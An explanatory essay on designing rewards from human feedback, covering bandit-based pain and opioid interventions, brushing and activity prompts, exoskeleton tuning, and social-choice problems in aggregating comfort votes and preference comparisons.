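w_a · x + α × u_a(x)

Here x is the list of facts about the patient, w_a is a list of learned weights for that type of session, and u_a(x) measures how uncertain the prediction is. The constant α sets how much the algorithm favours options with uncertain predictions. Suppose it predicts a reward of 0.44 for a recorded message, with an uncertainty of 0.05, and 0.42 for a long call, with an uncertainty of 0.2. With α at 0.3, the totals are 0.455 and 0.48, so the patient gets the call. If data from more calls reduces the call's uncertainty to 0.05, its total falls to 0.435 and similar patients get the message.

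LinUCB, like TAMER, uses only the reward for the current decision. If a long call teaches a skill that starts to help a month later, the call gets no credit for the improvement. Gajane and colleagues suggest that a model in which one week's choice affects later weeks might describe pain care better.

The trial randomly assigned 278 patients of the US Department of Veterans Affairs, 168 of them to the learning system. The others were offered ten 45-minute calls with a therapist. The main outcome was disability, scored from 0 to 24 on a questionnaire. Piette and his colleagues set out to show noninferiority, meaning that their programme was not meaningfully worse than standard therapy.

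It met this standard. According to the trial's abstract, which Neuroscience News reprinted, disability was 0.72 points lower in the learning group after three months (95% confidence interval from 2.06 lower to 0.62 higher) and 1.24 points lower after six months (from 2.48 lower to no difference).

| | Learning system | Ten 45-minute calls |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all ten weeks | 82% | 57% |
| Clinically meaningful improvement in disability at six months | 37% | 19% |
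| Clinically meaningful improvement in pain intensity at six months | 29% | 17% |

Healio's *For chronic pain, AI-assisted therapy may be just as good* (2022) quotes the researchers' estimate that the programme needed 30% of the therapist time. For a patient who attended every session, that would be about 135 minutes instead of 450.

### The programme and the learning

These are good results for the programme as a whole, but they do not show how much the learning contributed. Only the learning group had daily calls, which may help people notice their own progress, and recorded messages, which are easier to fit into a working week than a 45-minute appointment. Convenience alone might explain why more of these patients finished. A third group with the same calls and the same three types of session, but with the sessions allocated at random or by a fixed rule, would have isolated the effect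 of learning.

The saving in therapist time has a similar problem. A system that has learned nothing about the patients, and so predicts the same benefit from every session, will still choose the recorded message because it takes no therapist time.

As a partial substitute for the missing third group, the protocol proposed comparing the learning system with standard therapy separately for patients who enrolled early and late. If the system learns from earlier patients, its advantage should be larger among those who enrolled late. The same therapists were to treat both groups, so their growing experience alone would not produce this pattern. Gajane and colleagues mention weaker evidence, that patients' reported outcomes improved on average as the system gained experience. Learning should produce this trend, but so could therapists getting used to the 15-minute format or later patients being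 easier to help.

The reward also depends partly on the change in steps, which creates another complication. Suppose a patient usually walks 5,000 steps a day, drops to 3,000 for one bad week and then returns to 5,000. The increase raises the reward for whichever session the patient had in the week of the recovery. If long calls tend to follow bad weeks, they will look more effective than they are. LinUCB can correct for this only to the extent that its information about the patient distinguishes a temporary dip from a lasting one.

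Gajane and colleagues also tested the system with fewer of the patients' answers. They ran LinUCB for 50,000 interactions based on the trial's data, many more than the 1,680 weekly decisions that 168 patients could have produced. With all eight pieces of information, the average reward was 0.457 for women and 0.446 for men. Without the two questions about pain interference, it fell to 0.416 for women and 0.434 for men. The reward still included those answers, but the algorithm could not use them to choose a session. Women made up 12.5% of the patients. Gajane and colleagues say it is unclear whether differences of this size matter clinically.

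### A reward made entirely of answers

Piette's group also built a second system, PowerED, whose reward came only from what patients said. *An Automatically Adaptive Digital Health Intervention to Decrease Opioid-Related Risk* (Piette, Thomas and colleagues, 2023) describes 228 people who had visited an emergency department in pain and had recently misused opioid painkillers. Every week for twelve weeks, LinUCB chose a short recorded call, a longer recorded call or a 20-minute conversation with a counsellor.

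Patients answered three questions about the previous 24 hours: how often they had taken more opioids than prescribed, taken someone else's, or used them for other problems such as stress or poor sleep. "Several times" counted as 1, "once or twice" as 2 and "not at all" as 3. The system averaged the answers over the week and tried to minimise

risk = 7 − [(extra − 1) + (borrowed − 1) + (other uses − 1)]

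A patient who took extra pills once or twice, never borrowed any and often used them to sleep would have a risk score of 7 − (1 + 2 + 0) = 4. Anyone who reported taking no opioids all week got the best score, 1. The algorithm could use pain to choose the session, but pain did not count towards the score, so a patient whose misuse declined would count as a success even if their pain got worse.

The system initially favoured none of the three sessions, and it chose the counsellor 33.5% of the time in the first five weeks. After 125 weeks, this had fallen to 16.4%. Among patients with the highest initial risk, the estimated score fell from 2.3 at the start of the study to 1.3 after 120 weeks. Piette and colleagues adjusted for how far each patient had got in the programme, so the improvement is not just the usual progress from a patient's first week to their twelfth.

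The change in choices shows that the policy responded to experience, but it is less clear that the later policy was better. The study also randomly assigned some patients to ordinary care, but this analysis covered only the PowerED group. Different patients enrolled in the first and third years, and after the pandemic began, the researchers recruited by phone rather than in the emergency department. Either change could have affected the scores.

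The reports also gave the system little to learn from. About 81% of the 1,627 weekly scores in the analysis were already the best possible, and patients admitted to any of the three behaviours in only 311 weeks. Piette and colleagues think some patients understated their risk, and PowerED had no access to medical records that could have revealed this. The system cannot tell whether a session reduces misuse or makes patients less willing to admit it.

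Patients who said they had taken no opioids got other questions instead, so every call took about the same time. This may have helped a little to keep answers honest, since patients could otherwise have learned that denying opioid use shortened the call.

Patients answered only 51% of the automated calls. The share who answered at least one call a week fell from 89.5% in the first week to 65.9% in the twelfth. When someone answered none in a week, the system used their most recent week with data. Forty-six patients found the calls a burden and asked for fewer, so asking for reports can itself wear patients out.

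More trials use patients' reports to evaluate a system than to reward it. Gajane and colleagues cite a review of 627 trials of AI in healthcare, of which 152 included some outcome reported by patients. Researchers can use a questionnaire at the end of a trial to judge whether a treatment worked, but the answers do not change the treatment while the trial is running.

### Prompts to walk and to brush

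Two other health systems avoid most of these problems by measuring behaviour with sensors instead of asking how people feel. HeartSteps suggests that people be active, for example by taking a short walk, and is rewarded according to the steps they take in the next half hour. Oralytics sends messages encouraging people to brush their teeth and measures brushing with sensors in an electric toothbrush. Both systems still have to deal with people's annoyance at too many messages, which the sensors don't detect.

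*Personalized HeartSteps* (2019) describes two versions of the first system. In version 1, 37 inactive but healthy adults used the app for 42 days. Five times a day, the app decided at random whether to send a suggestion, with a probability of 0.3, for a total of about 7,770 decisions. Because the decisions were random, researchers could compare what the same people did with and without a suggestion, which the back pain trial did not allow. They used the data to set the learning algorithm's starting estimates and to build simulated users for testing it. Version 2 used the algorithm in a 90-day trial for people with mildly raised blood pressure.

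According to *Designing Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Digital Interventions* (2022), the plan for Oralytics was to enrol about 70 people for ten weeks and decide before each morning and evening brushing whether to send a message, for a total of 140 decisions per person. The messages offered feedback, information, or the chance to win a gift for oneself or a charity.

An algorithm that chooses messages only by their effect on the next brushing will send too many. Suppose a message would add 10 seconds of good brushing tonight, but the user has already had so many this week that another would make them pay less attention and reduce good brushing by 3 seconds on each of the next five occasions. The message would lose 5 seconds overall, but the algorithm counts only the 10-second gain. If the designer subtracts 15 from the reward for messages sent in this situation, the reward becomes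 −5 and the algorithm doesn't send the message. A user who has had few messages would not lose interest, so the designer would subtract nothing and the algorithm would send it.

Trella and Murphy (2022), in *Reward Design For An Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm Supporting Oral Self-Care*, explain why they preferred such a penalty to a more far-sighted algorithm. Brushing data are sparse and noisy, and the algorithm has to run for weeks without supervision, so it needs to be simple. The burden penalty lets a simple algorithm take some account of later effects. HeartSteps addresses the same problem by keeping a running total of recent suggestions, in which older ones gradually count for less. When the total is high, it requires a larger expected gain in steps before sending another suggestion.

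The penalty has to be about the right size, since a very large one would stop the messages altogether. Trella and Murphy built a simulation and used it to compare how the algorithm performed with different settings of the reward. The designers had the algorithm maximise a reward that differs from the outcome they wanted because they expected this to produce better brushing in the long run.

The simulation is the weak point. For the design of Oralytics, the researchers had data from an earlier study in which 32 people brushed for 28 days. Nobody in that study received any messages, so the researchers could see how people normally brush but not how quickly they tire of reminders. With advice from experts in oral and behavioural health, they had to assume the reaction that the burden term is meant to represent. Asking users a few questions about whether the messages annoyed them might have been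 a useful check.

### What the deployed prompts can show

Even a complete record of the algorithm's choices can give a false impression of learning. Suppose HeartSteps sends one user suggestions on 60% of mornings but only 30% of afternoons. It may have learned that this person responds better in the morning. But the algorithm makes some choices at random and learns from noisy step counts, so a few mornings early on when the user happened to walk more could have produced the same pattern.

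*Did we personalize?* (2023) uses resampling to separate the two explanations. The method simulates the same user many times with any real difference between mornings and afternoons removed, and the algorithm learns afresh each time. If a gap of 30 percentage points appears in 20 of 100 simulations, the original gap is weak evidence of personalisation. If it never appears, chance is a poor explanation. The test checks whether the algorithm found a real difference between situations, not whether the user became more active over three months.

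Trella, Zhang and colleagues (2024) report in *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* that the Oralytics algorithm ran in a registered clinical trial for people at risk of dental disease. They also used resampling to evaluate their design decisions for the algorithm. The project's second phase, a randomised controlled trial, was due to start in spring 2025. Such a trial can show whether the programme improves brushing, but researchers can attribute any improvement to learning only if the comparison group gets similar messages from a system that does not learn.

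### Exoskeletons tuned to comfort

An exoskeleton is a motorised frame that a person wears to help them walk. The best settings, such as step length or the timing and strength of its support, differ from one wearer to another. Tuning an exoskeleton suits learning from reports much better than a course of therapy does, because the wearer can try a setting and feel the result within minutes.

Many researchers instead tune the device to reduce the energy the wearer uses, which they calculate from the gases in the person's breath. This measurement makes little sense for some devices, such as the Atalante exoskeleton in *Human Preference-Based Learning for High-dimensional Optimization of Exoskeleton Walking Gaits* (2020). Atalante does the walking itself, so a change in the wearer's energy use would be a poor indicator of the quality of the gait. The study's researchers also knew of no other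 measurement that reliably corresponds to comfort.

Tucker, Novoseller and colleagues (2019), in *Preference-Based Learning for Exoskeleton Gait Optimization*, asked wearers of the Atalante exoskeleton which of two walks they preferred. They argue that this is easier than giving a score, because most people have no sense of what a 6 out of 10 would mean for walking in a machine. Their algorithm, CoSpar, also let wearers suggest improvements, which could point it towards settings it had not yet offered. CoSpar consistently found settings that wearers preferred. This supports the method as a way of finding comfortable gaits, but wearers' preferences were used both to train the algorithm and to judge its success, so they would not have revealed a gait that feels good but strains a joint over several months.

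In *Multi-Objective Human-in-the-Loop Bayesian Optimization of a Lower-Limb Exoskeleton*, Janwani, Lerner and colleagues (2026) had three people wear a leg exoskeleton with three adjustable settings and rate their comfort from 1 to 5 on a tablet while the researchers measured their energy use. The researchers looked for the Pareto set, which contains every combination of settings where no other combination improves comfort without raising energy use, or lowers energy use without reducing comfort. They did not decide in advance how much weight to give comfort. The wearer can choose from the set later, and choose differently on another day.

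The algorithm keeps a separate statistical model of each measurement, which predicts the result of untried settings and how uncertain each prediction is. To choose the next settings to try, it draws two random weights that add up to 1 and combines the predictions as

score = min(w₁ × economy, w₂ × comfort) + 0.05 × (w₁ × economy + w₂ × comfort)

Economy and comfort run from 0 to 1, with economy higher when the wearer uses less energy. The formula is mostly a weighted minimum, so it can find compromises that a weighted sum would miss. Suppose three settings have economy and comfort scores of (0.9, 0.1), (0.4, 0.4) and (0.1, 0.9), in the same proportions as the previous section's three fitness plans. With equal weights, the formula gives the middle setting 0.22 and the other two 0.075. Very unequal weights favour one of the extremes, so the algorithm explores the whole range by drawing new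 weights each time.

Janwani and colleagues found Pareto sets with several settings, which means that no single setting was both the most comfortable and the one that saved the most energy. When they tested pairs of settings again, the order was largely the same as before. Tuning the exoskeleton only to save energy would therefore have sacrificed some comfort for these wearers. Three people are too few to estimate how large this tradeoff usually is, and it probably depends on the device.

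As in PowerED, reporting is a burden. *Embodied Lower-limb Exoskeleton Assistance* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that giving preferences quickly tires the wearer. Here fatigue can distort the results, because a tired person may walk less efficiently and find every setting less comfortable. Janwani and colleagues limited the number of trials to what a wearer could manage without fatigue. They also collected several comfort ratings during each of the slower energy measurements, which gave them more reports without extra walking. An approach described in *Personalized Lower-limb Exoskeleton Assistance via Preference-based Bayesian Optimization* (2026) saves effort by accounting for how much two settings must differ before a wearer can feel the difference.

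## Combining the reports of many people

An exoskeleton's settings only have to suit one wearer at a time, but a thermostat in a shared office sets one temperature for everyone. If people's comfort reports disagree, the designer needs a rule that combines them into a single reward. Combining one person's fitness and comfort raised a similar problem, but that person could say which mixture they preferred. No one in the office can judge a mixture of everyone's comfort that way, because each person feels only their own.

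A system can often avoid a rule for combining people's reports if each action affects only one person. Two users of a fitness assistant can follow different plans, so the assistant never has to decide whose satisfaction matters more. It can keep a separate policy for each user, or one policy that takes the user's identity into account. The drawback is that each policy learns mainly from one person's reports. Some developers therefore train one model on everybody's feedback, even when each answer goes to a single person. They then need a rule for combining that feedback, even if they don't notice it.

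### Three people and one thermostat

Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla share an office and rate their comfort from 0 to 10 at three temperatures.

| | Ana | Ben | Carla | Sum | Minimum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 degrees | 9 | 8 | 1 | 18 | 1 | 72 |
| 22 degrees | 6 | 6 | 5 | 17 | 5 | 180 |
| 24 degrees | 2 | 4 | 10 | 16 | 2 | 80 |

The sum chooses 20 degrees, which leaves Carla freezing. The minimum and the product choose 22.

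Now suppose Carla feels exactly the same but uses larger numbers, so her scores double to 2, 10 and 20. The sums become 19, 22 and 26, so maximizing the sum sets the thermostat to 24. The products all double, to 144, 360 and 160, so maximizing the product still sets it to 22. This makes the product attractive when people use different units, but the result depends on where each person puts zero. If Carla adds 4 to each of her original scores, perhaps because she reserves the lowest numbers for real suffering, she reports 5, 9 and 14. The products are then 360, 324 and 112, so maximizing the product sets the thermostat to 20. The same change doesn't affect which temperature has the largest sum, since each total rises by 4.

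The product therefore needs a meaningful zero. John Nash introduced the product in his 1950 theory of bargaining, where zero is what each person would get if they reached no agreement. For the office, zero might be each person's comfort with the heating off, which the designer could ask for and subtract from that person's other scores. The designer would also have to exclude temperatures that leave anyone below zero, because two negative scores multiply to a positive number.

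The minimum depends on both the unit and the zero of each person's scale. A colleague who never gives more than 2 would usually determine the temperature alone. The minimum also ignores how many people are on each side. With four people who score like Ana and one who scores like Carla, the product is 6,561 at 20 degrees and 6,480 at 22, so it now narrowly gives the majority's choice of 20. The minimum would still give 22 if a hundred people scored like Ana and one like Carla.

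A designer might try to remove these differences by rescaling each person's scores so that their worst temperature counts as 0 and their best as 1. The sums are then 2 for 20 degrees, about 1.5 for 22 and 1 for 24, and doubling or shifting Carla's scores no longer changes them. But the rescaling assumes that everyone has the same amount at stake, and someone whose joints ache in the cold has more at stake than someone with a mild preference. No number of further reports on the same scale would show whether Carla's 1 is worse than Ana's 2.

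### Harsanyi's theorem for utilities and Arrow's for rankings

Two theorems from economics limit which rules a designer can defend. John Harsanyi's, from 1955, starts from people's preferences between gambles. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, states it with these assumptions:

1. Each person's preferences satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions for expected utility.
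2. The group's preferences satisfy the same conditions.
3. If every person is indifferent between two options, so is the group.

It follows that the group's utility is a weighted sum of the individual utilities:

V(group) = c + w₁V₁ + w₂V₂ + … + wₙVₙ

The theorem leaves the weights in the sum open. If Carla's utilities double, halving her weight restores the old ranking, and the assumptions give no basis for choosing between the two weights. They even allow negative weights. To make every weight positive, one must also assume that the group prefers an option whenever nobody objects to it and at least one person prefers it.

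The theorem also assumes utilities that describe how people choose between risks, which comfort scores may not do. Carla's scores of 1, 5 and 10 are utilities in this sense only if she finds 22 degrees for certain exactly as good as a gamble with a 4/9 chance of 24 degrees and a 5/9 chance of 20. People do not check this when they enter a score on a phone. Pitis notes that the theorem also fails if people disagree about the probabilities, though an agent could apply its own probabilities to everyone's preferences.

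The second assumption is the most controversial. Suppose Ana and Ben both want the desk by the window, which is worth 1 to whoever gets it and 0 to the other. Giving it to Ana and tossing a coin for it both yield a sum of 1, so an equally weighted sum ranks them equally. The economist Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that the coin is fairer, and many people would agree. The product of Ana's and Ben's average utilities favors the coin, since it is 0.25 with the coin and 0 if Ana is given the desk. But a group that prefers the coin violates independence, which implies that mixing two equally good outcomes cannot produce a better one. A designer who wants to use the product or the minimum for fairness has to give up some part of Harsanyi's assumptions.

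Kenneth Arrow's theorem, from 1951, concerns rankings. Each person puts the options in order, and a rule has to turn these rankings into a consistent ranking for the group. Arrow asked for four things:

1. The rule works for every possible set of individual rankings.
2. If everyone prefers A to B, so does the group.
3. The group's ranking of A and B depends only on how each person ranks those two.
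4. No single person's ranking always decides.

With three or more options and at least two people, no rule satisfies all four conditions. Majority voting, for example, can produce a cycle. If one person ranks the options A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A and a third ranks them C, A, B, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two votes to one.

Temperature is a fairly easy case, because most people have one ideal temperature and like others less the further they are from it. Majority voting then doesn't produce cycles, so the designer can avoid Arrow's result by giving up the first condition. In the office, majority voting would choose 20 degrees by two votes to one, however cold Carla was, because rankings don't show how much people mind.

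Scores contain more information than rankings, but they help only if the designer can compare them between people. Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that Arrow's problem remains even when everyone has a numerical utility, if the unit and zero of each person's scale are arbitrary. In the office example, the sum avoids this problem by assuming that a point is worth the same to everyone, and the product avoids it by assuming that everyone's zero is in the right place.

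### Preference learning as a Borda count

Training a reward model on people's comparisons applies a voting rule, though most developers do not choose one. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) studied data that depend on "hidden context", which is information the model is not given, such as who made each comparison. They proved that fitting the usual Bradley–Terry formula to such data ranks the options by their Borda count. In an election, an option's Borda count is the total it receives when each voter gives it one point for every option they rank below it. The equivalent for comparisons is the average probability that people prefer the option to another one.

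Suppose five people share an office. Three rank 20 degrees first, then 22, then 24. The other two rank 22 first, then 24, then 20.

| | Preferred to 20 | Preferred to 22 | Preferred to 24 | Average | Learned score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 degrees | – | 60% | 60% | 60% | 1.24 |
| 22 degrees | 40% | – | 100% | 70% | 1.55 |
| 24 degrees | 40% | 0% | – | 20% | 0 |

Training adjusts the scores until each option's predicted win rate, averaged over its opponents, matches the average in the data. The fitted model predicts that 58% of people prefer 22 degrees to 20 and 82% prefer it to 24. Both predictions are wrong, but their average, 70%, is correct. Raising an option's score raises its predicted win rate against every opponent, so of any two options, the one with the higher average win rate must get the higher score.

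The model therefore chooses 22 degrees, even though three of the five people rank 20 first. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this among the known failures of Borda counts, which can miss an option that beats every other head-to-head. The result seems quite reasonable here, because 22 is nobody's last choice. But if the designer removes 24 degrees from the list, 20 beats 22 by three to two, so the choice between them depends on a temperature that the thermostat will never use, which Arrow's third condition rules out.

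The dependence is harder to see with chatbots. Siththaranjan and colleagues assume unlimited data in which every pair of options is equally likely to come up. But a language model can produce a vast number of answers, and *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* notes that the answers available for comparison change as the model trains. Raters compare whatever the current model tends to write, so it is not obvious what set of options their votes apply to.

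People can also gain by misreporting. If the three who like 20 degrees falsely claim to prefer 24 to 22, the average for 22 falls to 40% and the average for 24 rises to 50%. The thermostat then goes to 20, which has the highest average at 60%. Averaging scores does not prevent this. In the first office, Carla could move the thermostat from 20 to 22 by reporting a 7 for 22 degrees instead of a 5.

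Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate a different weakness with a company that trains a college admissions chatbot on feedback from its customers, most of whom come from high-income families. These students would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US grant for students from poorer families. If 80% of users lose 1 point of utility when an answer mentions the grant and 20% gain 20 points, mentioning it raises utility by 3.2 points on average. But users prefer the answer without it in 80% of comparisons, so the chatbot learns to leave it out.

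If numerical ratings are comparable between users, a model trained to predict them by ordinary regression would learn the average and mention the grant. Comparisons can't reliably replace ratings. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover the ranking by average utility from such comparisons, however many it has. The ranking learned from comparisons does match the ranking by average utility when the hidden differences amount to the same kind of random noise for every option. Comparisons also give little weight to strong feelings, which isn't always bad, because a small group with extreme views could otherwise dominate the average.

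Their proposed remedy is a reward model that predicts a range of scores for each answer. A wide range means that people, or the standards they applied, disagree. They tested it on a public dataset in which some raters had judged which of two answers was more helpful and others had judged which was less harmful. When they trained the model on only one kind of judgement, the answer explained 89% or 77% of the variation in scores, depending on the kind. When they trained it on both kinds together, this fell to 53%, so the model had detected the disagreement even though it wasn't labelled in the data.

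They then used another version of the model and penalised answers whose scores varied widely. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers, this method scored the harmful answer higher 13.4% of the time, compared with 25.1% for an ordinary reward model. Its accuracy in picking the more helpful answer to harmless requests fell from 68.2% to 66.2%. The disagreement came from two sets of instructions, so the experiment does not show how well the method would find a minority of users with different needs.

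### People who discount the future differently

So far, each option has had one score per person. When the agent acts over months, people may also disagree about how much later rewards should count. Pitis shows that this disagreement causes problems even if everyone's reports are accurate and the weights are settled.

His example is about one person's wish to work and wish to play, but the same numbers can describe two people. Suppose that each day a household robot can either cook for Bob or repair the house for Alice. A day of cooking is worth 0.5 to Bob, whose discount factor is 0.5, and a day of repairs is worth 0.3 to Alice, whose discount factor is 0.9. The robot adds Bob's and Alice's returns together.

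| Plan | Combined return |
|---|---|
| Cook every day | 1.00 |
| Repair every day | 3.00 |
| Cook today, then repair every day | 3.20 |
| Cook for two days, then repair every day | 3.18 |

The robot should cook once and then repair the house. But tomorrow it will face the same table, and cooking once more will again look best. If it makes a new plan each morning, it will cook forever, which is the worst of the four plans.

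Pitis proved that no choice of fixed weights avoids the problem in general. He kept Harsanyi's assumptions and added dynamic consistency, which means that preferences held today about tomorrow must match those held tomorrow. He also required the rule to work for any combination of individual preferences and to take everyone into account. These requirements force the group's discount factor to equal both Alice's and Bob's, which is impossible if theirs differ. If their discount factors are equal, an ordinary weighted sum works.

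The robot can stick to its original plan by multiplying each person's weight by that person's discount factor after each day. On the second day, Bob's weight is 0.5 and Alice's is 0.9. Repairing every day is now worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.7, while cooking once more before starting repairs is worth 0.25 + 0.9 × 2.7 = 2.68, so the robot starts the repairs and continues them. It only has to remember one extra number per person.

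This works well for one person who procrastinates, but it's a strange way to treat Bob. After ten days his weight is about 0.001 and Alice's is about 0.35, so his wishes have almost stopped counting because he was impatient at the start. Pitis calls this problem a dictatorship of the first period and suggests letting the weights drift back towards their original values at a rate the designer chooses. In a numerical test where preferences gradually changed to favour occasional play, a fairly slow drift gave the first day's planner a return of 3.105, compared with 3.2 under full commitment, and still adapted to the new preferences. How fast the weights should drift back is again a question of fairness, which the mathematics doesn't settle.

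### Comfort votes in buildings

For years, building researchers have had people vote on comfort, and some have let the votes control the heating or cooling. In the clearest test of reinforcement learning, Lei, Zhan and colleagues (2022) trained a controller in a virtual environment and then let it control five settings in a real office (*A practical deep reinforcement learning framework for multivariate occupant-centric control in buildings*). The controller used a table of each person's comfort preferences and information about who was present. Total thermal acceptability, measured by the occupants' live votes, improved by 11%, and cooling used 14% less energy.

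Detecting who is present avoids some conflicts, because the controller doesn't have to account for the preferences of someone who has gone home. But the total could rise by 11% even if one occupant became less comfortable. Detecting this would require looking at each person's votes.

A system by Li and colleagues used a programmed decision procedure to adjust the thermostat continuously, based on phone votes and wristband data. According to *A Comprehensive Survey about Thermal Comfort under the IoT Paradigm*, it predicted people's preferences with 80% accuracy and reduced reports of discomfort by 53.7%. *A Scoping Review of Technological Approaches to Environmental Monitoring* describes a similar result, from tests in both single rooms and an open-plan space. In a single room, the system only has to predict one person's vote well, so an average over both settings would be a poor measure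 of how well it handled disagreement.

People also stop voting when nobody prompts them. In *Comparative Field Deployment of Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (2025), a learning system controlled residential heating for 30 days. Occupants could fill in a survey whenever they felt uncomfortable, and they did so three times. The first report came on the second day, when the indoor temperature had dropped, and the controller quickly gave more weight to comfort. The other two came when the room was at 18 degrees, the temperature the user had said they wanted. Estimated energy use was about 21% better than under the existing control, though with a wide margin of error. The occupants may have been mostly comfortable, but three reports give a learning algorithm very little data.

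Tekler, Lei and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing personalised thermal comfort models with Active Learning for improved HVAC controls*, tried to reduce the number of votes needed by asking occupants only about the thermal conditions where an answer would improve the comfort model most. They had preference data from 58 real occupants but tested the controller in a building simulation. *Cyber-Enabled Optimization of HVAC System Control in Open Space of Office Building* describes a controller that uses a standard formula for the average person in the first weeks, when there are hardly any votes, and switches to learned models as votes accumulate. In simulations covering six months in four cities, with simulated occupants, discomfort fell by 43% to 70%.

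The most recent of these studies, *From Thermal Preference Prediction to Adaptive Thermal Intervention* (Ihianle, Manu and colleagues, 2026), gives each person their own reward. It used an existing dataset in which people wore sensors during everyday activities and reported whether they wanted to be cooler, warmer or neither. For each participant, a model learned to predict these reports from heart rate, skin temperature and the weather. Three learning algorithms then used the predictions to choose temperature changes, with a penalty for unnecessary or unstable ones. The simplest algorithm, which looks only one step ahead, achieved the highest predicted comfort.

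The data contained no indoor temperatures or thermostat settings, so Ihianle and colleagues tested the algorithms in a substitute environment, where no occupant felt the changes. A high score means that an algorithm satisfied the predictive model, but the occupant might have voted differently. The study also doesn't solve the problem of the shared office, because accurate models of Ana, Ben and Carla would only reproduce the original table, and the designer would still have to pick a rule for combining their reports.

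### A reward model and a policy for each user

When people don't have to share the result, a system can use separate policies for them. Kim and Choi (2026), in *To Go Far, Go Together*, found that this can still leave some users badly served, for a reason unrelated to how well the system understands them.

Kim and Choi used two simple simulated robots, one that runs and one that hops, and populations of 12 or 100 simulated users. In the easiest setting, each user wants the running robot to move at a particular speed. The user compares short clips of movement, and the system fits a reward model to that user alone until the model predicts at least 90% of held-out comparisons correctly. They then measured satisfaction from 0 to 1 with a formula that the learning system did not have access to. The formula gives its highest score at the user's preferred speed.

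Training a policy from scratch on each reward model worked for users who wanted slow movement but failed for many who wanted fast movement. For one fast target, satisfaction stayed at 0.001 even after the researchers increased training from 0.4 million to 3.2 million steps. The reward model gave the right speed a high score, but the untrained robot never got close enough to that speed for small improvements to reach it.

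Kim and Choi's method, CurriPO, uses policies trained for easier users as starting points for harder ones. It saves every policy it trains and regularly tests each one against every user's reward model. Among the users for whom some saved policy is already a reasonable start, it picks the one who is worst served and continues training from the saved policy that suits that user best. A robot that has learned to run at a moderate speed for one user can thus learn to run fast for another. At the end, each user gets the saved policy that their own reward model rates highest, even if it was trained for someone else.

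For 100 users with different preferred speeds and error-free comparisons, the results were:

| | Mean satisfaction | Worst-served user | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate training on each reward model | 0.352 | 0.001 | 0.196 |
| Training on comparisons without a separate reward model (IPL) | 0.299 | 0.075 | 0.264 |
| CurriPO | 0.512 | 0.235 | 0.500 |

The geometric mean ranks methods in the same order as the product. CurriPO is best on all three measures. Of the other two methods, separate training has the higher mean, while IPL has the higher minimum and product. A developer therefore still has to choose a rule when evaluating a whole population, even though every user has their own policy, and when deciding whose policy to improve next. CurriPO compares users by how highly their best policy would rank among a common set of recorded movements. This avoids comparing raw scores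 but assumes that equal ranks mean equally good service.

CurriPO took 1.6 hours to train for the 100 users, compared with 22 hours for separate training, and still had the highest mean satisfaction when the comparisons contained errors. These are good results for a method that trains policies in a simulator, but real users' preferences would not all lie along a scale of speeds.

Language-model agents allow a lighter kind of personal policy. In *Personalizing Large Language Model Agents with Small Policy Models*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) leave the language model unchanged and add a small policy for each user that selects how the model proceeds. In their main test, the policy chose whether to use the earlier conversation, whether to verify information or ask for what was missing, and whether to answer directly, concisely or with guidance. These choices give 2 × 3 × 3 = 18 combinations.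 After each task, the policy received a single score for the combination it had used.

With so few scores, learning about 18 combinations separately would take too long. The FABLE method instead estimates the effect of each component and each pair of components, so it can apply what it learns about a user's dislike of long answers to combinations it has not tried. It starts with the user's stated preferences as evidence that later scores can correct. Learning cannot change permissions or mandatory confirmations, so the policy can only choose among actions that are already allowed, however much reward a forbidden one might bring.

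Jin and colleagues tested FABLE on simulated customer-service tasks for an airline, a shop, a telephone company and a bank. They assigned each simulated customer a preference for either short answers or guided explanations. The reward combined task success, a computed measure of whether the answer's length suited that preference, and a small penalty for extra steps.

| | Combined reward | Match with preferred length | Task success |
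|---|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 0.563 | 0.435 | 0.608 |
| One simple learner shared by both kinds of user | 0.552 | 0.481 | 0.588 |
| A simple learner for each kind of user | 0.580 | 0.579 | 0.592 |
| FABLE without the user's initial statement | 0.569 | 0.553 | 0.583 |
| FABLE without learning from scores | 0.635 | 0.693 | 0.625 |
| FABLE | 0.640 | 0.717 | 0.625 |

The shared learner matched people's preferences less well than the separate ones, as expected when half of the users want the opposite of what the other half want. But most of FABLE's advantage came from asking users at the start what they wanted. After 20 tasks, learning from the scores had improved the match by only another 0.024. FABLE's gain in task success over the language model alone was too small to distinguish from chance. A stated preference about length is easy to act on, so feedback might matter more for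 preferences that people can't describe in advance.

A designer can group people with similar preferences, as a compromise between one policy for everyone and one for each person. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to learn such groups and applies it to real data on people's choices between train journeys. The method assumes that people broadly agree on how well each journey serves a given value but weigh the values differently. It learns a shared scale for each value, a set of weights for each group, and which group each person belongs to.

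They judge the grouping by two measures. Representativeness is the average share of a person's choices that their group's weights predict correctly, and conciseness is how often the two most similar groups disagree. A single group would represent many people badly, while a group for each person could represent everyone well but would leave many groups nearly identical, each with only one person's choices to learn from. A fitness assistant could likewise start a new user with the policy of a similar group and adjust it as that user's reports come in. This would not work for an office thermostat, because putting Carla in a different group from Ana and Ben would not make her side of the room warmer.

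## User satisfaction as the goal and a learned reward beneath it

In the examples so far, a designer chose the rule that combines the signals into a reward, and the agent learned from that reward. Silver and Sutton would let the user's satisfaction shape the rule instead, through the two levels of learning described in the first section. In the fitness assistant, the inner process learns which plans to suggest, and the outer process adjusts the reward and keeps the adjustments that raise the user's Sunday ratings.

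Let η (eta) stand for the adjustable settings of the reward function, such as the weights on activity and sleep. The scheme is then

inner level: π_η = the policy that maximises E[Σ γᵗ r_η(t)]

outer level: η* = the settings that maximise E[user feedback under π_η]

where r_η(t) is the reward at step t under the settings η. The user's feedback does not appear in the first line, so it affects the policy only through η. This also makes the outer level slow. Nobody can tell how good a set of weights is by looking at the weights. The agent has to learn from them first, and the user has to live with the resulting plans for a while.

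### 52 ratings and 525,600 readings

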